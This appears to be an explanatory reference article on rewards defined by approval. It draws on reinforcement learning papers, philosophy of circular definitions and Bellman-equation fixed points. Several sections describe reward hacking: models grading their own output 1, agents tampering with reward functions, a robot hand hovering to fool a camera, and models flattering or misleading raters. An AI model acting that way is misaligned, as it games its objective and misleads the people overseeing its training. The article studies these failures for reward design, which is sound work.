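# Rewards defined by the agent's or a rater's approval: when they guide an agent and when they are empty

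## What it means to reward an agent by approval

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The score is a number called the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward in total. In textbook cases the reward records a plain fact, such as a win at chess. For many tasks nobody can name such a fact, so designers use approval instead, giving the agent a high reward when an evaluator thinks well of what it did. Approval means any positive evaluation of an action or an outcome. The evaluator may be a person, a second program or a part of the agent itself.

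When someone else's verdict sets the reward, the agent has a target it did not choose. An agent rewarded by its own verdict can approve of whatever it was going to do anyway, so the reward may not guide it at all. Most real designs fall somewhere between these two cases, and it is often hard to tell where from the wording of the reward.

### Agents, rewards and values

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard vocabulary. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then receives a reward and a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each state or output. The value function is the agent's estimate of the total future reward obtainable from a state. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot receives a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects and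 loses 3 each time its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it. When the battery is nearly flat, the robot still receives the full reward for the next can it collects, but the state has a low value because a rescue may follow. "Objective" is the wider term for whatever designers build or train an agent to maximize.

In a language model, the policy is the model itself and the action is the text it writes. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two such models with REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods. After each response, the training program subtracts a running average of past rewards from the new reward. It then makes the response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. So only differences in reward change the model. If every response earns the same reward, the running average approaches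 that reward and the adjustments shrink to zero.

Reward and value can differ. The forum post *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a highly addictive drug. A person's reward function (the brain's built-in scoring of pleasure and pain) would score the drug highly, yet many people avoid it because their value function assigns it a low value. Some also take naltrexone or disulfiram, which in effect edits their reward function to match their value function. Anyone who writes "the agent's own approval" into an objective therefore has to say whether they mean reward or value.

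The textbook chapter also counts whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The computation of reward always belongs there, even when it happens inside an animal's body, because reward defines the task facing the agent and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". A reward defined by the agent's own approval breaks this rule. Under the rule, the agent may still know exactly how the reward works, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it.

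### A summary writer under three rewards

Take a language model that reads an article and writes a short summary of it. Its designers could reward it in three ways:

- (a) The model writes a grade between 0 and 1 under its own summary, and that grade is the reward.
- (b) A rater, meaning a human evaluator who scores or compares an AI system's outputs, reads the summary, and the rater's score is the reward.
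- (c) A grading program scores the summary. The designers made a copy of the program before training began, and nothing updates the copy afterwards.

Africa and Ting formalize version (a). The model's action is a pair (*y*, *g*), where *y* is the text and *g* is the grade, and the reward is *g*. The reward doesn't depend on the real quality of *y*, so the model gets the highest reward, 1, for any pair (*y*, 1), whether *y* is an excellent summary or nonsense.

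Some made-up scores for three possible summaries show the difference:

| Summary | Highest reward available in (a) | Rater's score in (b) | Frozen grader's score in (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the article | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fluent, with one invented fact | 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| A line of commas | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The column for (a) is flat. A model trained on this reward can learn to write 1 under its work, because a summary graded 1 earns more than the same summary graded 0.5. But it learns nothing about summaries, because a faithful summary graded 1 earns as much as the commas with the same grade. The columns for (b) and (c) are not flat because those versions use a score that the model does not write.

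### Empty, inaccurate or open to tampering

Complaints about approval-based rewards tend to combine three separate questions: whether the objective ranks anything, whether it ranks the right things, and whether the agent can change the ranking. A reward can do well on one and badly on another, and the fixes have little in common.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal notion of emptiness. It calls a reward function trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected total reward. Version (a) is not trivial on the set of all policies the summary writer could follow, because low grades earn less, but it is trivial on the set of policies that always award a 1, which are the ones training favours.

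An objective is informative if it ranks some behaviours above others regardless of what the agent already prefers. This notion is useful when a model grades honestly by its own taste, a case that triviality doesn't quite cover. The test is whether the objective would give two agents with opposite starting preferences the same ranking, with at least one behaviour strictly above another.

Suppose one model initially favours long, ornate summaries and another favours terse ones. Under (a), if both grade sincerely, each gets the most reward for the kind of summary it already favours, so the reward directs it towards its own initial preference. If both have learned to write 1 every time, the reward doesn't rank summaries at all. Under (b), a given summary gets the same score from the same rater whichever model wrote it. The same is true under (c), provided that both models face the same grader.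 If the designers instead make each frozen grader by copying the model it will grade, the two graders start with opposite preferences, and freezing preserves them.

Approval that an agent gives itself can still pass the test, though, because where the standard comes from matters more than who gives the reward. *Reward Function Design* proposes, as a conjecture about the brain, that people reward themselves with pride many times a day by imagining how their friends and idols would react to them. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans would feel a little pride when putting on a pair, even with nobody watching. If this is right, the person gives the reward but the friends' taste sets the standard, so two people with the same friends but opposite instincts about jeans would get the same ranking.

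An objective can pass this test and still be a bad one. A reward of one point per comma, for example, is perfectly informative but inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues give a strict definition here as well. Two reward functions, such as the one the designers want and the proxy they use, form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the total reward under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a robot cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

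In the table of made-up scores, the frozen grader and the rater form a hackable pair. The grader scores the summary with the invented fact slightly higher than the faithful one, so a model trained on (c) could raise its grader score from 0.80 to 0.85 while the rater's score falls from 0.90 to 0.40.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, reproduces an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's total reward under the frozen function kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. The agent had not tampered with the reward function, which was informative but wrong in places, and had instead found those errors.

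Under the strict definition, a constant reward is never hackable, whatever the designers want, because no change of policy can raise it. An empty objective therefore passes the strict accuracy test, which is a good reason to check for emptiness separately. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both order all policies identically or one of them is trivial. Almost every real proxy fails that standard. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is conservative, since it counts any possible path to a worse result, however unlikely training is to take it. For a rater's score, the practical question is how far training can push the score before the errors dominate.

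Wireheading means raising the measured reward by acting on the measuring process instead of doing the task. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre and neglected food and sleep. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Designers hope the two will match as long as certain conditions hold, such as nobody rewriting the reward program or interfering with the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function when it influences that function by making one of these conditions fail.

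Africa and Ting show with a short calculation why an agent that can tamper with its reward would do so. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one tampering action always yields 1, and honest actions yield at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. Let γ (between 0 and 1) be the factor by which the agent discounts each step into the future. Tampering at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn. One honest step followed by the best possible future earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, which is positive whatever the value of γ. The argument assumes that tampering is always available and carries no penalty, and it needs *r* to be below 1 because honest actions that earned a perfect score would do as well as tampering.

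In version (a), the agent tampers with its reward just by writing a 1, so emptiness and wireheading look like one problem. In (b) they are separate problems, because the rater's score is informative but a model could still flatter the rater or mislead them about the article. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already alter their users' moods to produce more "likes". An agent with complete control over its rater would be in the same position as in (a), since it could get a 1 for any text. The grader in (c) has no mind to influence, so to change it the agent would have to gain access to the file or the machine that holds it. Freezing the grader therefore protects against one kind of influence, but it also makes the grader's errors permanent.

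The distinction between inaccuracy and tampering is not always clear. A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. One can describe this as exploiting a poor judge or as corrupting what the judge sees. Skalse and colleagues argue that the distinction is imprecise in general, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering whose effects show up in the state of the world. Leike and colleagues keep the distinction because the two problems need different remedies. A mistaken reward function needs better training, while one exposed to tampering needs more secure software, hardware and feedback. That seems reason enough for someone designing a reward to keep the two apart.

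### Why anyone defines a reward by approval

Despite these hazards, we can't replace approval with a written rule for most tasks, because nobody knows how to write one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the original to someone who can read only the summary, which is a sensible standard but not one anyone can compute. The usual automatic substitute, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with human judges about 57% of the time when comparing summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the team's better models, which were trained on human judgements.

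People can often recognise what they cannot specify or perform. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare short video clips of its behaviour, which took about an hour of human time. A reward formula for a backflip is hard to write, and nobody could demonstrate one with the robot's body. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They compare this to a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take very long to find but little time to verify. They make an exception for bare yes-or-no answers, which are about as hard to judge as to give unless they come with an explanation.

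People also disagree about which outputs are better. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. An approval-based reward replaces a rule nobody can write with a judgement people can make, though inconsistently, and it is useful only if that judgement exists independently of the agent.

### The order of the checks

Checking a proposed objective in the following order can save work, because an early failure often makes the later questions pointless.

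1. Does the definition contain the thing it defines? If "good summary" means "summary the model would grade highly", what does the model's grade depend on?
2. How many different assignments of values satisfy the definition? If every summary can carry a 1, it settles nothing.
3. Under what conditions does approval count? A rater who has not seen the article may approve of an invented fact.
4. Which version of the evaluator counts, the one from before the agent acted or the one it leaves behind?
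5. What do human ratings convey about the quality that the designers care about?
6. Can the agent change its rater's mind, and does it help to rate proposed actions instead of their outcomes?
7. What does training do when the model is its own evaluator, through its confidence in an answer or a grade it writes underneath?

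## Checking whether the definition presupposes what it defines

The definition "x is good if and only if I approve of x" means that everything I approve of is good and that I approve of everything good. Whether anyone could use it to find out what is good depends on what approving is. If approving of a summary means judging it to be good, the definition is circular because it relies on the word it is meant to define. It is not circular if approving is something an observer can recognise without the word "good", such as a smile or a button press.

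### What approving involves

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates gets him to agree that the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious. So the gods' love cannot be what makes the acts pious, since the acts' piety is the gods' reason for loving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) cites the dialogue as an early case of philosophical interest in definitions.

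The encyclopedia article *Ethical Subjectivism* reports a modern version, directed at the theory that "this action is right" means that the thought of the action gives me, at this moment, a feeling of approval. Critics reply that people often feel approval because they judge an action right, in which case the judgement can't be the same thing as the feeling. They also argue that we can distinguish approval from other warm feelings, such as relief, affection and amusement, only as the one that a judgement of rightness produces. If that is correct, we need "right" to explain "approval", even though the feeling itself contains no judgement.

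The philosopher W. D. Ross, in a lecture on goodness in the Gifford Archives, argues that a precondition for using a word need not be part of its meaning. Nobody sincerely says "it is raining" without believing it, yet the sentence is about the weather. Similarly, probably nobody calls a thing good without having a favourable attitude towards it, which makes it tempting to define "good" by that attitude, but the speaker need not be asserting the attitude. Ross also objects that defining good things as the ones worth admiring is circular, because admiring a thing includes thinking that it is good.

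This objection assumes that approving of something involves judging it to be good, which seems true of only some kinds of approval. An editor's verdict on a summary surely includes a judgement about its quality, but laughing at a joke need not. Another lecturer in the Gifford Archives compares approval to taking off one's hat to an action, or saluting the person who did it. On that view, moral judgements are neither true nor false. Someone who salutes an action isn't attributing any property to it, including goodness, so the definition isn't circular. It is then less obvious why approval should settle what is good, but that is a worry about whether the definition is accurate.

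Appealing to other people's approval does not automatically avoid circularity. In *Naturalistic Definitions of ‘Right’*, also in the Gifford Archives, Ross notes that evolutionary writers at times defined "right" by the approval of the community. If the members of the community approve of an act by judging it right, the definition still presupposes what it defines.

A definition of "good" as what people approve of can also become circular when it is revised to allow for mistaken approval. One revision says that good things are those that *deserve* approval, or that there is reason to approve of. Philosophers test this with a demon who threatens to torture someone unless she admires his saucer of mud. The threat gives her an excellent reason to admire the mud, which is still worthless. To exclude such reasons, the definition must count only those that come from whatever makes a thing good,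 and so it uses the word it was meant to define. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen proposed a definition in 2006 that is openly circular in this way. Others, including Crispin Wright and David Lewis, tried to describe ideal conditions for approval.

It helps someone writing an objective to ask what produces the score. When a rater scores a summary, she records a number that anyone can read without having an opinion about summaries. The definition "a good summary is one that the rater scores above 0.8" is therefore not circular. The rater needs some notion of a good summary to choose a score, but she already has one and doesn't get it from the definition.

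### The parallel argument about colour

"Red is what looks red" has the same form, with "red" on both sides, and philosophers have studied it in more detail. Pettit (2003), in *Looks as Powers*, reports that many of them think we can know a priori (without investigation) that an object is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, attack a more ambitious use of this formula. Some philosophers hold that when a tomato looks red to us, the property our experience represents it as having is just a disposition to look red in standard conditions. Boghossian and Velleman ask whether the "red" in "disposition to look red" names the same property the account is supposed to explain.

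If the "red" in "looks red" names a different property, red\*, then tomatoes tend to look red\*, but nobody has shown that they are ever red\*. That is a problem for these philosophers, who wanted to show that our colour experience is mostly accurate. If it names the same property, the account uses that property to explain what it is to look red.

Boghossian and Velleman do not think that circularity alone is enough to sink an account. They point out that "courage is a disposition to act courageously" is circular, and useless to someone who has no idea what courage is, but it does convey that courage is a disposition to behave in a certain way. They then compare two answers to the question of who Sam is:

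- "Sam is the father of Sam's children." This won't identify Sam for a stranger, but it does convey that he has children, and it places him in a relation to himself that a person can have.
- "Sam is the father of Sam's father." This places him in a relation to himself that nobody can have.

They argue that the colour account has the same defect as the answer about Sam's father. For a tomato to look red and not blue, it must look disposed to look red and not blue. But "look red" has to be explained in the same way, so the tomato must look disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on. The series never ends, so the experience never represents one colour rather than another. Using the word "red" at some stage would end the series, but only if the word there meant something other than the disposition.

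The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had avoided this circle by explaining red as a disposition to appear in parts of the visual field that have a quality other than red, which he called red′ ("red prime"). Boghossian and Velleman agree that the visual field has such qualities but argue that the theory misdescribes seeing. If objects had one colour and the visual field another, we would see a veil of colours in front of things. They think the theory fits pain much better, because a person who pricks a finger feels the pain in the finger and perceives the pin only as something that causes pain.

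A similar regress arises for approval. Suppose "good" means "judged good by me", and I am trying to judge whether a summary is good. Then the thought I am trying to form is "I judge this summary good". Replacing "good" with its definition gives "I judge that I judge this summary good", and each further substitution adds another layer. The thought never contains anything about the summary that could make me judge one way or the other. If "good" instead means "gives me a warm feeling when I read it", the substitution stops at once, because I can identify the warm feeling on its own.

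Boghossian and Velleman cite John McDowell and David Wiggins among the philosophers who are not troubled by the circle in the colour account. They reply that a circular statement can be true, and can teach us something about a property, without being able to convey the concept to someone who lacks it. McDowell and Wiggins also favour a similar treatment of the comic and, perhaps, of the good. McDowell treats the circle as an advantage in the case of comedy, arguing that no amused response can be described independently of finding things comical, so comedy can't be a matter of projecting such a response onto the world. Boghossian and Velleman answer that the regress then affects our perception of things as comical too.

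The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The regress seems to me a serious problem for anyone who uses the formula to specify what an experience or thought contains. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that two things go together, for example that the funny jokes are the ones that amuse people, because nobody needs to have that claim in mind to laugh.

A designer who equates good summaries with those the rater judges good needs only the weaker claim, as long as the rater has a standard of her own. The reasoning would become circular if the designer instructed her that good summaries are the ones she judges good and she had no other basis for judging.

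### When a circle is harmless

The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone (1997) offered a test that separates these cases. He calls an account of a concept analytically circular if the concept appears in the conditions for applying it. He calls the account inferentially circular if one could not establish that those conditions hold without already having established that the concept applies. An account can be analytically circular without being inferentially circular, and people can then still use it to find out what the concept applies to.

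Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, illustrates the distinction with two definitions of a cow. Both mention cows, and both refer to the mind of a particular person:

- x is a cow if and only if this person *knows* that x is a cow.
- x is a cow if and only if this person *believes* that x is a cow.

Nobody can know a falsehood, so to confirm that the person knows that Bessie is a cow, we have to confirm that she is one. The definition with "knows" therefore doesn't help us confirm that Bessie is a cow. It does somewhat better at ruling things out, since a person who doesn't believe that Bessie is a cow doesn't know it. With "believes", we can ask him. His belief doesn't depend on whether Bessie is a cow, so the word "cow" does no harm inside the description of what he believes. Humberstone calls this use of "believes" a protective embedding.

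The definition with "believes" is usable, but it is an inaccurate definition of a cow because the person might be wrong.

A designer can easily make the same substitution by accident when writing an objective. The score is enough to check whether the rater "believes that the summary is good", but not whether the rater "recognises that the summary is good" or "correctly rates it as good", because these also require the summary to be good. If a specification uses "recognises" or "correctly" without saying how to determine whether the summary is good, the program that computes the reward will probably use the plain score.

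It also matters whether the belief is the evaluator's own. An outsider can find out whether I believe a summary is good by asking me or watching what I do with it. Before I have made up my mind, I normally can't answer the question that way and have to look at the summary. But suppose my only standard for summaries is "good if and only if I believe it is good". Then none of the summary's features matter, and I have no belief yet to consult. Embedding "good" in a belief lets an outsider apply the definition once I have a verdict, but it doesn't help me reach one. My verdict has to come from something other than the definition, such as a habit or a prior taste.

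Burgess thinks that Humberstone's test is too demanding. He argues that the familiar definitions of colours fail it if we ask what would make them true, although most philosophers regard them as benign. He proposes looking instead at the inferences people actually use. A shopper who sees that a tomato looks red, and has no reason to suspect the lighting, is entitled to say that it is red without proving it, which would require ruling out every abnormal condition. Burgess calls this kind of entitlement warranted assertability and uses it as his standard. By that standard, the colour definitions are not inferentially circular.

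This standard seems more sensible for a rater's approval too, since nobody confirms that a rater was free of every distortion before using her score. It also makes the verdict provisional. A designer who later learns that the rater had not read the article is no longer entitled to rely on her score.

Whether a circular definition is harmless also depends on its purpose. Burgess distinguishes definitions that could teach a newcomer a word from definitions that bring out what competent users already know, and he denies that we are always entitled to demand the first kind. "Red is what looks red" is no use to someone who has never seen colours, but it may correctly describe how the rest of us use the word. We have to ask which purpose a reward's definition serves. Bringing out existing knowledge might be enough for a model that has already learned what people mean by a good summary, but a model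 trained from scratch doesn't have that knowledge.

### Trying out a circular definition

All of these tests ask whether a person could use the definition. Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed a way of working out what a circular definition settles, which they set out in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993). Their starting point is that a circular definition does not directly fix the extension of a term, meaning the set of things the term applies to. It gives a rule for revising a guess about the extension. The procedure is as follows:

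1. Guess an extension for the term G. Any set of things will do, including the empty set.
2. Go through the things one by one and ask whether each meets the defining condition, reading "G" in the condition as "belongs to the guess".
3. Collect the things that meet the condition. This set is the new guess.
4. Repeat from step 2, and then try the whole procedure again from every other starting guess.

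A thing definitely counts as G if, from every starting guess, it eventually enters the set and stays in. It definitely does not count as G if, from every starting guess, it eventually leaves the set and stays out. Otherwise, the definition does not settle whether it is G. The full theory continues the process beyond every finite stage, but a small example does not need that.

This example reuses the three summaries from the table of made-up scores: the faithful one (A), the one with an invented fact (B) and the line of commas (C). Each summary can be in or out, so there are eight possible starting guesses, and every run must begin to repeat itself within eight steps. A summary is error-free if it contains no false statement. A is error-free, and so is C, because it states nothing. The table below shows the runs of three circular definitions from four of the eight guesses.

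| Starting guess | G if and only if G | G if and only if not G | G if and only if error-free and either G or not G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None, for ever | All, none, all, … | A and C, for ever |
| A only | A only, for ever | B and C, A only, B and C, … | A and C, for ever |
| B only | B only, for ever | A and C, B only, A and C, … | A and C, for ever |
| All three | All three, for ever | None, all, none, … | A and C, for ever |

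If we define G by "G if and only if G", applying the definition to any guess about G returns the same guess. Different guesses therefore lead to different stable answers, and the definition gives us no way to choose between them. The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same problem, since we can call it true or false without contradiction.

"G if and only if not G" has no stable answer. At each step, every summary in the set leaves it and every summary outside it enters. The liar paradox, "This sentence is false", has the same pattern and was one of the puzzles that led Gupta and Belnap to the theory.

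The definition that mentions errors settles after one step, whatever the starting guess. Every summary is either in the current guess or not in it, so "either G or not G" is true of all three, and only the absence of errors affects the result. A and C definitely count as G and B definitely does not, even though G appears in its own definition. The definition is still inaccurate, because the commas count as G, but requiring a summary to cover the article's main points would fix that.

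Someone might object that the G in that definition is idle and that one could just delete it. That's true, but a circular definition can also settle when the repeated word does some work. Take four summaries of 20, 30, 40 and 50 words, of which only the shortest contains an error, and define a summary as G if and only if it is error-free and no shorter summary is G. Starting from the empty set, the steps run:

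- the summaries of 30, 40 and 50 words
- the summary of 30 words
- the summary of 30 words again, and so on

If the starting guess is that all four summaries are G, the next set is empty, and the run then goes through the same steps. Every other starting guess also ends with only the 30-word summary. The shortest summary is ruled out at once because it contains an error. This lets in the 30-word summary, which then rules out the longer ones. The definition therefore picks out the shortest error-free summary. Without the clause containing G, it would pick out all three error-free summaries.

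Some definitions fall between these extremes, ruling out some answers but leaving several possible. The forum post *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* compares a pair of definitions of "big dog" and "small dog", under which any dog could be either, with the definitions that programs use to sort data into clusters. The clustering definitions say that a cluster's points are those that best fit its parameters, and that its parameters are an average over its points. The program guesses one, computes the other, and repeats.

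Suppose a program sorts summaries of 20, 60 and 100 words into a short and a long group, putting each summary in the group whose average length is closer to its own. If it starts with 20 and 60 together, the averages are 40 and 100, and the 60-word summary stays in the short group. If it starts with 60 and 100 together, the averages are 20 and 80, and the same summary stays in the long group. The lengths rule out some results, such as the 20-word summary in the long group and the 60-word one in the short group, but where the 60-word summary ends up depends on the starting guess.

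The starting guess corresponds to an agent's initial preferences. Under "G if and only if G", two agents with opposite tastes each find their own taste confirmed, so the definition fails the test for an informative objective. Under the definitions that settle, both agents end up with the same set. Circular wording alone therefore does not prove that an objective is empty. That depends on whether the definition also contains something that the agent's own verdict does not supply, such as an article to check against, and whether this is enough to override the starting guess. A guess that comes back unchanged is called a fixed point, and the same idea applies when goodness is a number instead of a yes or no.

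The absence of circular wording also proves little. A reward based on the grade a model writes under its own summary is empty, even though the grade is a digit anyone can read without relying on the word "good".

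## Writing the objective as an equation and counting its solutions

When approval comes in degrees, a designer can use an equation between numbers to express an objective that refers to approval. Each solution is a fixed point. If there is exactly one solution, the objective determines the value of every state, but there can also be many solutions or none.

The standard equation for values in reinforcement learning is the Bellman equation:

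V(s) = r(s) + γ max V(next)

Here V(s) is the value of state s, r(s) is the reward for being there, γ is the discount factor, and "max V(next)" is the value of the best state the agent can move to. If chance affects where an action leads, the agent averages V over the possible next states before picking the best action.

Having V on both sides of the equation is normally harmless. Bertsekas (2016) notes in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* that with discounting and bounded rewards, the equation has exactly one bounded solution. Value iteration finds it by starting from any bounded guess and repeatedly revising it with the right-hand side, much as Gupta and Belnap do with circular definitions. With γ = 0.9, each revision shrinks the gap between two guesses to at most 0.9 times its size. Revising a solution leaves it unchanged, so the gap between two different solutions would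 have to shrink and stay the same, which is impossible.

That argument assumes that r does not depend on V. A reward for the agent's own approval breaks the assumption.

### Two rooms and an agent that rewards itself

Suppose an agent's start state has two doors, one to room A and one to room B, and the agent can't leave either room once inside. Let γ be 0.9. Room A leads only to itself, so V(A) = r(A) + 0.9 V(A). An ordinary reward of 1 per step in room A would make V(A) equal to 10, and the start state, with no reward of its own, would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. This example and all unsourced calculations below are this reference's own.

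Now let the reward for each state be the agent's own value for it, r = V. The equation for room A becomes V(A) = V(A) + 0.9 V(A), which holds only if V(A) = 0. The same goes for B. The agent has no reason to prefer either door, so the objective ranks nothing. (The equation for the start state holds for any number at all, but that number has no bearing on which door to take.)

But value iteration would not find this solution, in which the agent is indifferent between A and B. If the agent's first guess is 3 for A and 7 for B, the next guesses are 5.7 and 13.3, followed by 10.83 and 25.27. The guesses move away from zero and the gap between them grows, so a program that iterated the equation would amplify whatever preference it began with.

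V is a total over the whole future, while r is an amount per step, so a more careful designer might rescale V before using it as the reward. A room that gives a reward of 1 per step is worth 10 in total, and multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.1 turns the 10 back into 1. The designer therefore sets r = (1−γ)V. The equation for room A becomes V(A) = 0.1 V(A) + 0.9 V(A), which simplifies to V(A) = V(A), the numerical version of "G if and only if G".

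The values A = 3 and B = 7 solve the equation. The agent then receives 0.7 per step in room B, which adds up to the 7 it expected. But A = 7 and B = 3 also solve it. An agent that initially prefers either room will go there, collect what it predicted and find no error in its values. Either initial preference satisfies the objective, so the objective fails the test for being informative.

Adding an outside reward doesn't necessarily help. If the designer keeps r = (1−γ)V and adds a bonus of 1 per step in room A, the equation becomes V(A) = 1 + V(A), which has no solution. Each round of value iteration adds 1 to the value of A indefinitely.

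What matters is the combined weight on V(A) on the right-hand side, which is γ plus whatever share of V(A) the reward contains. The solutions for a room are:

| Combined weight on V(A) | Solutions with no outside reward | Solutions with an outside reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | Every number | None |
| 1.4 | 0 | −2.5 |

A single solution can still be wrong, as the bottom row shows. With a combined weight of 1.4, the only solution gives a negative value to a room with a positive reward. If room B has no reward and a value of 0, this solution ranks B higher. A designer could reach this weight by giving the agent half of its unscaled V as a reward, since 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The combined weight needs to be below 1, which also guarantees that value iteration converges.

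### Mixing self-approval with an outside reward

Suppose the designer gives half the weight to an outside reward, which is 1 per step in room A and 0 everywhere else, and the other half to the scaled self-approval (1−γ)V. The equations are:

- V(A) = 0.5 + 0.05 V(A) + 0.9 V(A), so V(A) = 10
- V(B) = 0.05 V(B) + 0.9 V(B), so V(B) = 0
- V(start) = 0.05 V(start) + 0.9 × 10, so V(start) = 9/0.95, or about 9.47

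The combined weight is 0.95, so this is the only solution. Some outside reward has restored a definite ranking, so an agent ends up preferring room A whether it starts with A = 3 and B = 7 or with the opposite values.

The start state is worth 9.47 here, against 9 when the outside reward has all the weight. To see why, let x(s) be the outside reward and λ the weight on self-approval. The equation is:

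V(s) = (1−λ) x(s) + λ(1−γ) V(s) + γ max V(next)

Moving the self-approval term to the left-hand side gives (1 − λ + λγ) V(s) = (1−λ) x(s) + γ max V(next). Dividing by the bracket gives an ordinary Bellman equation, with no self-approval in it:

V(s) = [(1−λ)/(1−λ+λγ)] x(s) + [γ/(1−λ+λγ)] max V(next)

The factor in front of x(s) is a positive constant, so it doesn't affect any ranking. The factor in front of the next state's value is the effective discount, γ/(1−λ+λγ), which equals γ when λ = 0 and rises towards 1 as λ does. An agent that partly rewards itself therefore behaves exactly like a more patient agent that cares only about the outside reward. This happens because the future counts twice, once through the discounted value of the next state and again through the reward. For example, the start state has no outside reward, but the agent approves of it because it leads to room A, and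 that approval adds a reward of 0.05 × 9.47, or about 0.47.

| Weight on self-approval (λ) | Effective discount | Total value of 1 per step under that discount | V(start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 10 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 19 | 9.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 91 | 9.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 901 | 9.99 |

The third column is a common rough measure of how many steps ahead an agent looks. Even 1% outside reward fixes the ranking of the two rooms, but the agent then looks about 900 steps ahead instead of 10.

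A longer horizon can change what the agent does. Suppose one door leads to a single reward of 1, and the other to a single reward of 1.08 one step later. At a discount of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 0.97, so the agent takes the immediate one. With half the weight on self-approval, the effective discount is 0.947, the delayed reward is worth 1.02, and the agent waits. A designer who adds self-approval but wants to keep the original trade-off between sooner and later rewards would have to lower γ.

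If λ = 1, the effective discount is 1 and the outside reward disappears, so the reward r = (1−γ)V gives an undiscounted problem with zero reward. Such problems can have many solutions. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) gives the smallest example, a single state with no cost and no discounting, whose Bellman equation reduces to the state's value equaling itself. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) reports examples of undiscounted problems with infinitely many states that have no solutions, finitely many or infinitely many between two known ones.

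An equation with many solutions can still rule out some values. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), an agent in one of two states loses nothing by staying there and loses 1 by switching to the other. The equation holds for any two values that differ by at most 1, so it rules out larger differences but allows either state to rank above the other. If the agent assigns 0 to its current state and 1 to the other, switching and staying look equally good, although switching gains it nothing.

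We should therefore also ask whether the solutions lead to the same actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the same standard to reward functions that a program infers from data. Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, and this is harmless if they all lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

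Fixing some values from outside can also restore uniqueness. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) studies tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about what happens over time. If the discount is below 1, the true value function is the only solution to its equation. If the discount is exactly 1, uniqueness also requires setting the solution to zero in every set of states that the agent cannot leave and where it fails the task. For the two rooms with r = (1−γ)V, someone would have to supply the values of both A and B, which are the entire solution.

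### A utility function for any behaviour

An objective can also be empty because the designer read it off the agent's behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that every policy is optimal for some utility function, at least when the agent can't modify itself. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent's latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and no agent can do better. Everitt and colleagues need this result to analyse agents that rewrite their utility functions, but it also limits what we learn from being told that an agent maximises its utility.

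With γ = 0.9, an agent that always obeys the policy collects 10 in total. If the policy is to take door B, then taking door B is optimal under this utility function, but we could write another utility function that makes door A optimal. We therefore can't predict which door the agent will take if we know only that it maximises some utility function.

Each of these utility functions is informative as long as someone chooses it without looking at the agent. The objective becomes empty when the policy in its definition is whatever policy the agent has. "Reward the agent for acting as it sees fit" has this defect, and a designer's attempt to infer an agent's goals by assuming that everything it does is right might have it too.

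### Paying for changes in approval

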